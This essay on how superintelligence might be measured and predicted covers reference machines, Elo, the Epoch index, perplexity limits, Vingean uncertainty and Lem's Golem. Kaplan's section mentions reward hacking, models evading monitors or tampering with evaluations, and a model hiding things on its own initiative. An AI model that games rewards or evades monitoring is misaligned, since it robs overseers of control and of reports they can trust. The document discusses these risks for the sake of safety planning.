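The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In theory, choosing a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs, fixes the language. Suppose environment A has a shortest program of 2 bits on one machine and environment B has one of 12 bits, and these lengths are reversed on another machine. One agent gets the full reward in A and nothing in B, and a second agent does the opposite. On the first machine, the first agent scores 1/4 and the second scores 1/4,096. On the other machine, their scores are reversed.

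For many uses of complexity, this choice hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, and the two complexities differ by at most that length. A 1,000-bit translator changes a complexity of a million bits by at most 0.1%. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, the same 1,000 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^1,000.

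Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the ranking depends entirely on this choice. For any computable agent, even one that always does the same thing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Take an agent that always presses the left button.
2. Imagine an environment that gives the full reward as long as the agent presses left, and nothing once it presses anything else.
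3. Build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" simulates this environment. Its weight is then 1/2.
4. Make every other program on the machine start with 100 zeros, so that all of them together weigh at most 2^−100.
5. The button-presser scores at least 1/2, and no agent can beat it by more than 2^−100.

Leike and Hutter also showed that an AIXI designed for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

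Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because some environment always rewards the other agent's habits. A definition of "smarter" that required this wouldn't depend on the choice of machine, but it would never rank one agent above another.

Nobody would honestly choose a machine designed to give a high score to an agent that only presses a button, and under most ordinary programming languages that agent would probably rank far below a good chess program. The result is more of a problem when comparing two superintelligences that both do nearly perfectly in simple environments, because the choice between reasonable languages could easily change which of the remaining environments count more. People would have to choose a language that seems natural to them, and a superintelligence might find a different one simpler.

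### Contests between machines

Two machines can also be compared by letting them play each other. The rules decide who wins, so nobody has to understand the moves. Elo ratings, which chess uses, turn the results into a scale. If your opponent's rating is d points above yours, your expected share of the points is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

Against an engine rated 700 points higher, Magnus Carlsen at his peak would have an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7% of the available points. In a thousand games that is about 17.5 points, which could mean 35 draws and 965 losses.

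Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A group of machines could therefore rate each other even if no human had ever played chess. A superintelligence without rivals could play its own earlier versions. If each version scored 64% of the points against the one before, ratings would rise by 100 points per version, and the tenth successor should score 99.7% against the original.

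That last prediction could fail, because a single number can't describe every set of results. Three programs might each beat one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors. A version could also learn to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses without getting much better against other opponents.

Draws limit how high chess ratings can go. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose an engine draws 98% of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 2%. The perfect player then scores 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points. If the engine drew every game, the lead would be zero, even if the perfect player needed only a millionth of the computing power. Organisers of engine tournaments already start many games from unbalanced positions, with each engine playing both sides, because too many games would otherwise end in draws.

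Programs have already worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a machine can match those results but never improve on them. We can use them to grade any machine's moves in those positions, however far it is above us elsewhere.

Two machines playing Go could move to a bigger board before their play became perfect. The usual board has 361 points, but they could use one with 10,000, and then a larger one. Every board size has a perfect strategy, but there is no largest board, so this series of contests has no highest level. People would have chosen the game, but the machines would set the standard of play. The results would still measure only skill at Go, and a machine could be superb at it without being able to design a drug.

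### Putting models and tests on one scale

Most useful work has no opponent, so developers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test is

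1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the same kind of curve as in the Elo formula, with the test as the opponent.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 174 should score 92%. The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests.

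In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A year later, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it, and the scoreboard in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists both companies at 174.

A gap of 20 points has no meaning outside the index. When Epoch AI described the framework behind it, leading models were improving by an average of about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 30 and dividing a by 30 would give much larger numbers but the same predictions. The index also has no mark for human level, although people could take the tests and get a score.

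The index becomes unreliable when models get nearly everything right. In the example, a score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the test's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 69 points above, and a perfect score would put it infinitely far above. The 23-point gap between 99% and 99.9% depends on fewer than one question in a hundred, so a few bad questions could hide it completely.

AI models have already come close to the highest score they can legitimately get on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Epoch AI can extend its index by adding harder tests, but people have to write them.

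### When people can't write or grade the tests

Kinniment and colleagues already describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". People could still test a much smarter system with problems that are easy to make and check but hard to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large random primes and give the system the product to factor, using longer primes to make the next problem harder. This works until somebody finds a fast way to factor, which would make problems of almost every length easy. Factoring also tests only one skill.

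Unsolved mathematical problems are another source, since a proof checker can confirm an answer that no person could have found. But their difficulty is hard to measure. If every model fails at a problem, it could be slightly too hard for the best model or a thousand times too hard. Once every model solves it, it no longer helps rank them.

Machines could also write the tests, though METR's trial suggests they aren't good at it yet. A smarter system might do better, but people would then have to trust its questions and its marking.

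Two systems far more intelligent than people could test each other by setting problems whose answers a simple program can check. Suppose each sets 100 problems that it can solve itself. If the first solves 20 of the second's and the second solves 90 of the first's, the second is probably better at that kind of problem. People would only have to trust the checking program, without understanding the problems. The method doesn't cover tasks such as judging a novel or a political plan, because a simple program can't check the answers.

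Some critics reject the idea of a single scale. Notes from the Circus quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. An index can be useful without that assumption, as long as models that do better on one test also do better on most others, which we can check. But this could stop being true far above human level. One system might be better at mathematics and another at persuasion, and their ranking would then depend on how many tests of each kind the index included.

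### Predicting text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The *log-perplexity*, also called the loss, is the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

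Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. A model that always split its probability equally between four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

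On this scale, models passed the human level years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models in two experiments, one counting how often their best guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. People did consistently worse in both, even against fairly small models such as the smallest version of GPT-3, which was far worse than most adults at reasoning or writing a sensible essay. The comparison may be unfair because the participants hadn't spent years practising this odd task, but it still shows that a system can predict text better than people while being worse than them at nearly everything they use text for.

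The scale also extends far above the ability of the people who wrote the text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factor it. Likewise, a model has to work out in advance the result of an experiment that a scientist wrote down after seeing it.

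The lowest possible loss is above zero, because some text is unpredictable. If a page contains a random password of eight lower-case letters, even a perfect predictor loses 8 × ln 26, or about 26 units, on those letters. Nobody knows how much of ordinary text is unpredictable. A model whose loss on some dataset fell from 0.99 to 0.76 would have closed 59% of the gap to the minimum if the minimum were 0.60, and 96% if it were 0.75.

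Two very different minds might have almost the same loss close to the floor, so distinguishing them would take a lot of text. If the loss varies by about 1 from token to token, independently, an average over a million tokens is accurate to about 0.001. Accuracy of 0.00001 would take ten billion tokens.

This measure also depends on humans because they wrote the text being predicted. A superintelligence that had learned only from telescopes and laboratory instruments would be terrible at predicting our books. We could instead measure how well it predicts instrument readings, but someone would still have to choose which readings to include.

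### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to set shared limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's models on internal code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

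If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that did the mathematics. Nobody could have guessed from this modest fall that GPT-3.5 would hold a conversation and the other model would solve open problems. Pachocki accepts that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first value that none of them will go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might, for example, be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't suggest a value or a date.

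In a joint statement on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

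NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as wanting limits on how smart superintelligence can get "relative to people". Such limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Chalmers fixed his baseline at current human standards to prevent this. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, and perplexity can't show how far a model is above people in general, since even small models predict text better than we do. Developers could still agree on a limit of, say, 0.70, but they would need other evidence to decide how far above people that is.

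Companies would also struggle to compare their figures, because they use different texts and divide them into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies' code would still differ. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a worry that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in how it divides text, and reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape could come from the measurement.

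### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks.

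Kaplan supports this with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that we can use loss to estimate roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

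Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. So the two agree on the facts but disagree about how much those facts matter for a limit. thezvi reads OpenAI's curve as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, and that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. If so, loss would have been a poor warning until late 2025 and a better one since GPT-5.3.

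Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A developer that had to keep its loss above 0.70 could train a smaller model and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning. This could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a score for fully trained models, such as the Epoch index, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But it depends on tests that people can write, so it could become uninformative for a superintelligence just when a limit mattered most. Perplexity doesn't depend on such tests, because it can be measured on new text, which is always available.

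Kaplan also proposes testing directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. According to IT之家, he thinks making independent monitoring models more capable as the monitored models grow can help catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations. Such a test compares a model with its monitor instead of with a person. If a model evades its monitor in 1% of attempts and its successor does so in 20%, the monitor has fallen behind, however intelligent either is by other measures. People would still need to know about successful evasions to count them. They can arrange this in a staged test, but not when a model hides something on its own initiative.

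## Would a superintelligence face a singularity of its own?

Hutter compares how rapid growth in computing power would look to insiders, who are software minds taking part in the acceleration, and to outsiders, who are ordinary humans watching it. He imagines the insiders living in a simulated world, perhaps starting out as copies of human minds.

Suppose all the extra computing power goes into running this world twice as fast, minds and surroundings alike. The insiders can't tell the difference from within, because their clocks and their colleagues' replies speed up as much as their own thinking. If they can observe the real world, it appears to slow down, and the people there seem slower but no less intelligent.

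The doubling series is therefore uneventful for the insiders. Their speed doubles every two years of their own time, and their endless future fits into four calendar years. After 20 doublings they have lived through 40 years, and only two minutes of the four calendar years remain. An outsider's one-second hello would then last 12 days for them, and ten doublings later it would last 34 years.

Hutter points out that a black hole does the reverse. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer never sees them cross the event horizon.

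The insiders notice nothing only if everything they depend on speeds up with them, but their computers are in the outside world. If a factory takes a month to make the next set of chips, then after 20 doublings of the insiders' speed, they experience that month as a wait of more than 87,000 years.

They would also notice if only their minds sped up. Hutter expects such minds to become more reflective but less informed, because they would have more time to think about each observation and fewer observations per hour of thought. If the extra computing power added more minds instead, no individual would get faster or smarter. The society as a whole might become smarter, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but its members wouldn't feel the change.

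Insiders who became smarter, not just faster, could notice the change by keeping a list of problems they had failed to solve and retrying them later. So Hutter's argument works better for growth in speed than for growth in intelligence.

### What outsiders would see

For a while, outsiders could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. They could still measure rough properties such as heat, but Hutter doubts they would connect these with intelligence.

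Hutter supports this by arguing that insiders have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory, and that perfectly compressed information looks random. Any remaining pattern could be used to compress it further. Suppose insiders use four signals, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They could write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which takes an average of 1.75 bits per signal instead of the 2 bits needed with codes of equal length. An outsider could see that A was four times as common as D in the original messages, but if each signal is independent of the others, every bit of the compressed messages is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

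The insiders might not compress everything perfectly. One wrong bit can garble a compressed message, so they would probably add extra bits to catch errors, and outsiders might detect the resulting pattern. Outsiders can watch from a safe distance if the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better computers. But if the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, Hutter expects outsiders to lose the competition for resources and have to flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. Those outsiders would certainly notice the expansion, though they might not understand it.

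Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved, because insiders would notice no change and outsiders would see only noise. He asks in what sense it would then have happened. But a system that can solve problems its predecessor couldn't has improved, whether or not anybody notices. Outsiders could, however, understand their recordings by replaying them slowly if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not too far below it.

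### Predicting a smarter mind

Even if insiders experience no explosion, they may be unable to foresee their own future. *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vernor Vinge, means being unable to predict exactly what a smarter mind will do while being fairly confident that it will succeed. For example, you can predict that a chess champion will beat you without knowing which moves the champion will play.

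The reference entry *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move by the chess computer Deep Blue, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents in any position, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

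You also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move you gave only a 2% chance, you suspect the move is stronger than you realized, but if RandomBlue makes it, you assume it is a blunder. With unlimited computing power, you could follow your probabilities through every possible game, and they would imply the same result against both opponents. You can't do that, so your belief that Deep Blue will win contains information that your forecasts of its moves leave out.

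This uncertainty disappears in a simple game such as noughts and crosses. If you already know the perfect strategy, a smarter player can't surprise you with a better one.

### A horizon that moves with the mind

The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that expects to improve:

1. A mind expects a successor that will make better choices than it can in some field.
2. If the mind could predict all of those choices in time, it could make them itself.
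3. It would then be as good as the successor, which contradicts the first step. So there are some choices it can't predict.
4. The mind therefore has a prediction horizon, which starts when the successor takes over.
5. Once the mind has become the successor, it can make those choices itself. If it now expects an even better successor, the argument applies again, and the horizon has moved up.
6. If improvement has stopped or reached a ceiling, the mind has no smarter successor to expect, and this horizon disappears.

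Nothing in the argument depends on the human level, so it applies equally to a system a million times more capable than people.

The words "in time" are important. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, but this would take far too long. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. A superintelligence with enough hardware could run its successor's program to see what it would do, but that would mean switching the successor on.

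The argument doesn't show how much the mind can foresee. If it agrees with its successor on 99% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, it has about a 50% chance of predicting 69 decisions in a row. At 90% agreement, it has about the same chance of predicting six or seven. Small differences can also accumulate over generations. If each version agrees with the next on 99% of decisions and the changes don't cancel out, the original agrees with its hundredth successor on only about 37%.

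A mind that improved in small steps would therefore predict its near future better than its distant future, however smart it became, but it would never reach a point where all its predictions failed at once. This gradual loss of foresight is much less dramatic than the opaque wall that Vinge's fellow writers felt across the human future.

How far away the horizon seems also depends on which clock is used. Suppose the insiders in the doubling series can always foresee the next three doublings. By their own clock, they can always see six years ahead. By the outside clock, their foresight covers three and a half years at first but only about 105 seconds after 20 doublings.

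Even a mind that never improved again couldn't foresee everything. It might not know what it would conclude after thinking for another minute, because finding out would require doing the thinking. Chaos would also limit its predictions, as it limits weather forecasts. AI Impacts calculates that after 12 bounces, an atom-sized error in a pinball's starting position grows as large as the disks the ball bounces off.

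### Does it help to design the successor?

A superintelligence might understand its successor much better than chimpanzees understood us, because it would design the successor. Chimpanzees didn't choose our abilities or inspect our brains before we arrived. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would choose moves aimed at winning, because they had written the rule it used to choose them. Similarly, according to Arbital, a designer has to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. The designer can still know general facts, such as what the successor is trying to achieve and how it searches for a solution.

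The designer may also be able to check the successor's work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes a solution you wouldn't have thought of from one you might not recognise even if somebody described it to you in advance. The example is a person in the 11th century who sees the blueprint of a modern air conditioner but doesn't know the physics that makes it work. Chimpanzees are in that position with vaccines. A superintelligence might be better off, because it could check every line of its successor's proof of a theorem even if it couldn't have found the proof itself.

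So the comparison with chimpanzees probably exaggerates how mysterious the next version would be. But the designer could understand its successor's design without knowing what the successor will discover, just as someone can build a telescope without knowing what they will see through it. If the successor found a new source of energy, the designer's plans could change in ways it would not have foreseen by studying the successor's code.

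A designer also learns less from predicting success when the goal is vague. Predicting that Deep Blue will win covers what most people want to know about a chess game. But a designer who predicts that its successor will understand the universe still doesn't know what the successor will find or what it will do next.

The designer's advantage is also greatest for the next generation. The designer may know its immediate successor's code, but a later version will have a design that it couldn't have thought of. If the successor is a neural network that the designer trained, the designer may not understand even that version well, which is also a reason to fear that the successor's goals will differ from its own.

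### Golem's decision

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem imagined a superintelligence that faces a much sharper break. The superintelligence, Golem XIV, is a supercomputer that the American military built to plan wars. It refuses and gives lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead. In one lecture, it describes what happens to a mind as it grows.

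At first a strengthened human brain just gets smarter, reaching an IQ of 200, 300 or 400. Then it enters a "zone of silence", where its old way of thinking no longer works and the next one doesn't work yet. If it gets through, it has a very different kind of intelligence. There are more zones above the first. Golem has crossed one, and another computer, Honest Annie, has crossed two. Golem XIII, an earlier machine, went deep into the first zone and got stuck. Its builders didn't understand what had happened and called it a schizophrenic defect.

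A mind can't know beforehand whether it will get through a crossing or be trapped in it. Planning a safe crossing takes abilities it will have only after crossing, and Golem says that no general theory can predict what will happen to every mind. Golem crossed by dividing itself into one part to be rebuilt and another to do the rebuilding. It also kept a rescue program to revive it if the crossing failed. It later realised that the program couldn't have worked, because the process was partly irreversible, and that it had had "more luck than sense".

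Golem also warns that past success is a poor guide. A mind can get through a zone in a form that will never get through the next one, as insects did when they evolved external skeletons. Past success would be a poor guide even without this problem, because only minds that have survived so far can ask the question. Suppose each zone traps half the minds that enter it. Of 1,000 minds, about 125 would get through three zones with a perfect record, and about half of those would fail at the fourth.

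A software mind might have the safer option of sending a copy first. But success and failure can look alike to a less intelligent mind. Golem XIII is stuck and can't communicate, while Honest Annie has succeeded but hardly says anything, and Golem finds her about as hard to talk to as people find Golem. The original could test its copies with problems it can't solve but whose answers it can check. If 12 out of 20 copies came back with correct answers, it could estimate its own chance of crossing at about 60%. The original would then have 12 smarter rivals, and the test wouldn't show whether they had taken a form that would trap them later.

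The story isn't evidence that such zones exist. Golem admits it doesn't know why intelligence should come in layers. In a short comment on the book, Lem wrote that Golem's views were generally his own, though exaggerated, but that readers should take the story of its parting from humanity with tongue in cheek. A milder version is quite plausible, though. A system that could improve further only through a large redesign might have to choose between staying as it is and taking a large risk.

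Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, treats Golem as an example of a technological singularity. Golem is the singularity for the people in the story, but it would face its own at the next zone, where its methods of predicting its future would fail. So whether a superintelligence would face a singularity of its own may depend on whether there are gaps between levels of intelligence. If there are none, it would face only a limit on prediction that moves forward as it improves.

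A mind might also have limits without knowing it. Golem compares a thinker to a traveller who can go round the Earth forever without meeting an edge. Only an observer above the surface can see that the Earth is finite. Golem thinks it can see people's intellectual limits in the same way, but it doesn't know whether the levels above its own ever end. A superintelligence that found nothing left to improve could therefore have reached the highest possible level, or could just be unable to imagine a higher one.

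One night, both machines fall silent for good. The narrator of the afterword doesn't know whether they moved on to a higher level or came to a bad end on the way.

### Endless novelty, as the system itself sees it

A system that kept improving might surprise itself forever. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that makes this idea precise. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or scientific papers, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

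- It is *novel*. If the observer stops learning after artifact t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict than any given one before it. In symbols, for every T after t there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- It is *learnable*. Seeing more artifacts always makes a future one easier to predict, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t and both are before T.

A simple example that meets both conditions is L(t, T) = T − t. The error is 1 for the next artifact and 10 for the tenth one ahead, and this is still true after a million artifacts. The horizon stays the same distance away even though the observer keeps learning.

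A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict each new one.

Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it, and an alien that knew far more about aircraft might find nothing new in it. Similarly, a Go expert can keep learning from a program that keeps improving, but an average player eventually can't work out how to use its moves, and an oracle that already knows perfect play is never surprised by them.

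Hughes and colleagues also give a compression-based version of the definition. The observer must need more and more bits to describe the artifacts, but a longer history must let the observer describe each one in fewer bits. This fits Hutter's comparison well. If outsiders can't find any pattern in the insiders' signals, a longer history doesn't help them, so the insiders' world isn't open-ended for them. The insiders know how to decode the same signals, so they might keep learning from them.

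The definition also allows a system to be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which trained by playing against itself and learned from the new moves it found. Another example is a person who has a series of sudden insights, each building on the last. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence with a better memory than ours might still find itself open-ended after people could no longer learn from it.

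Such a system would always have discoveries ahead that it could not yet predict, but they would make sense to it by the time it reached them. If its discoveries stopped being novel, it would be like the Go oracle, with nothing left to surprise it. If they stopped being learnable, its own later work would look like noise to it, even though it had followed every earlier step. That would be the closest thing to a singularity from the system's own point of view.

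However, a system could be endlessly surprising without getting smarter, for example by proving ever more obscure theorems while improving at nothing else. Despite the paper's title, a superintelligence also doesn't have to be open-ended, at least on the usual definition. A system that beat people at virtually every kind of thinking would still qualify if it eventually ran out of new ideas.

A system also couldn't tell from its past whether the surprises would continue. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, because the tasks weren't varied enough and its neural network was too small. A superintelligence in a richer world could keep surprising itself for a billion years before the surprises leveled off too.

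## Could a superintelligence think thoughts humans cannot follow?

A superintelligence that kept surprising itself might still explain each discovery to us afterwards. We may be able to follow a smarter mind's reasoning even if we couldn't have predicted it, just as you may not foresee a chess champion's next move but can still see the point of it once the champion explains it.

What "human level" means depends partly on whether such explanations would always work. If minds above ours only have more speed and memory, the human level is one point on a continuous scale. If some of them can have thoughts that no person could grasp, there is a real boundary between them and us, and "singularity" could be a name for crossing it.

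### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no such boundary above us. In his view people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that has an explanation if they have enough time and memory. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
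2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, by working through the program one step at a time.
3. People can also invent explanations, criticise them and replace them, and no subject is off limits.
4. A superintelligence would still be a program running on a computer.
5. So it could be faster than people and remember more, but it couldn't have an explanation that people were unable to reach.

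An alphabet is universal in a similar way. A set of picture signs can only express what it has pictures for, but 26 letters can spell any English word, including words nobody has invented yet. A bigger alphabet might make words shorter, but it wouldn't let us spell any more of them.

Only the third step is in doubt. Someone could work through a chess program by hand for years, arrive at an excellent move, and have no idea why it was good. So the second step only shows that people could reproduce a superintelligence's answers. The evidence that people could also understand those answers is that they have explained far more than evolution prepared them for. If human brains have stayed the same for 60,000 years, the kind of brain that made stone tools also worked out quantum mechanics. But there could still be a limit to what such a brain can understand that we haven't reached.

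Deutsch draws a boundary between minds that can explain anything and minds that can't. Humans are above it and chimpanzees are presumably below. On his view, a machine that became a universal explainer would become a different kind of mind, but later improvements would only make it faster or give it more memory.

### Better minds and closed problems

Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence allows for talents that no human has. People with congenital amusia can have normal hearing and high intelligence but fail to recognise familiar tunes, and playing the tune more slowly doesn't help. All humans might have a similar deficit in some kind of thinking and not notice it, because nobody has the talent. But a person with amusia can still study the score and learn how the tune is built, so lacking a talent doesn't always prevent someone from understanding an explanation of what others do with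 it.

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. A rat, for example, will never form the concept of an electron, however long it lives. McGinn thinks people may be closed to some problems in the same way. The best-known candidate is how brains produce consciousness, which might be ordinary science to a different kind of mind.

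A defender of Deutsch can reply that rats can't ask about electrons, while people can state the problem of consciousness and reject bad answers to it. But people might be able to ask a question without being able to understand its answer. A closed problem is also hard to tell from one that is merely unsolved. If a superintelligence solved the problem and taught people the answer, we would know it had never been closed, but failed teaching wouldn't prove that it was closed, because we might just need a better teacher or more time.

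If a machine designed a drug that cured every patient, we could see that the drug worked without understanding how the machine found it. So a result may deserve to be called intelligent even if nobody can explain it to us.

### How long is "enough time"?

Suppose a person can work through one simple step of a calculation every second. One core of an ordinary processor performs at least a billion steps a second, which would take the person 32 years without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours a day. A leading AI chip does about 10^16 operations a second, which would take one person about 320 million years. Eight billion people could share the work and finish in about two weeks if no step had to wait for another, but each would follow only a tiny part of it.

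Understanding can be much quicker than following every step. A machine that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time does about a billion additions. Most people can follow a shorter method in a minute, which is to pair the first number with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. Each of the 500 million pairs adds up to 1,000,000,001, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000.

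Some things can't be described or explained briefly. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so more than 99.9% of these strings have no description that saves more than ten bits. Some chess moves may also lack a short explanation. In one position with seven pieces, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Computers found this by exhaustive search, and many of the moves may have no explanation shorter than that search. If so, the computer has no explanation either, so this isn't a counterexample to Deutsch.

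The difficult cases are those in which an explanation exists but is extremely long. Suppose it is ten million pages long and a person can absorb 20 pages a day. Reading it would take about 1,370 years, and even someone who lived that long would forget most of it. If they forget 0.1% of what they know each day, their knowledge levels off at 20,000 pages, because at that point they forget 20 pages a day, as many as they learn. They would finish remembering 0.2% of the explanation.

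Deutsch assumes enough memory, and an ordinary brain doesn't have enough for an explanation of ten million pages. Notes and colleagues help, though a reader who has to look everything up may never see how the parts fit together. Brain implants might help more. Hutter expects that if people enhanced their brains without limit, the artificial part would grow and eventually make the biological part superfluous. The beings who could finally understand the explanation might therefore not be people in any ordinary sense. Everyone else would be unable to follow it in practice, even if Deutsch is right in principle.

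### Playing the recording slowly

Replaying the fast minds' world in slow motion, as Hutter suggests, would test whether they differ from us only in speed. People could follow the replay if they were already close to an upper bound on intelligence, where minds can differ only in speed and how much information they have, but Hutter doubts that we are that close.

Slowing down a recording of a superintelligence's thoughts wouldn't help people follow them if the difference in intelligence were large. A dog wouldn't understand a recording of a physics lecture at any speed. Even if people could follow the superintelligence's thoughts, they would have to choose which ones to watch. If superintelligent minds were a million times faster than ours, replaying one day of their lives at our pace would take more than 2,700 years.

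People who failed the test with a recording might still learn from a patient teacher, so failure wouldn't prove that they could never understand. Hutter also considers that the machine minds could slow down and give people information as fast as they could digest it. He expects this to work only briefly, because a human brain has limited capacity.

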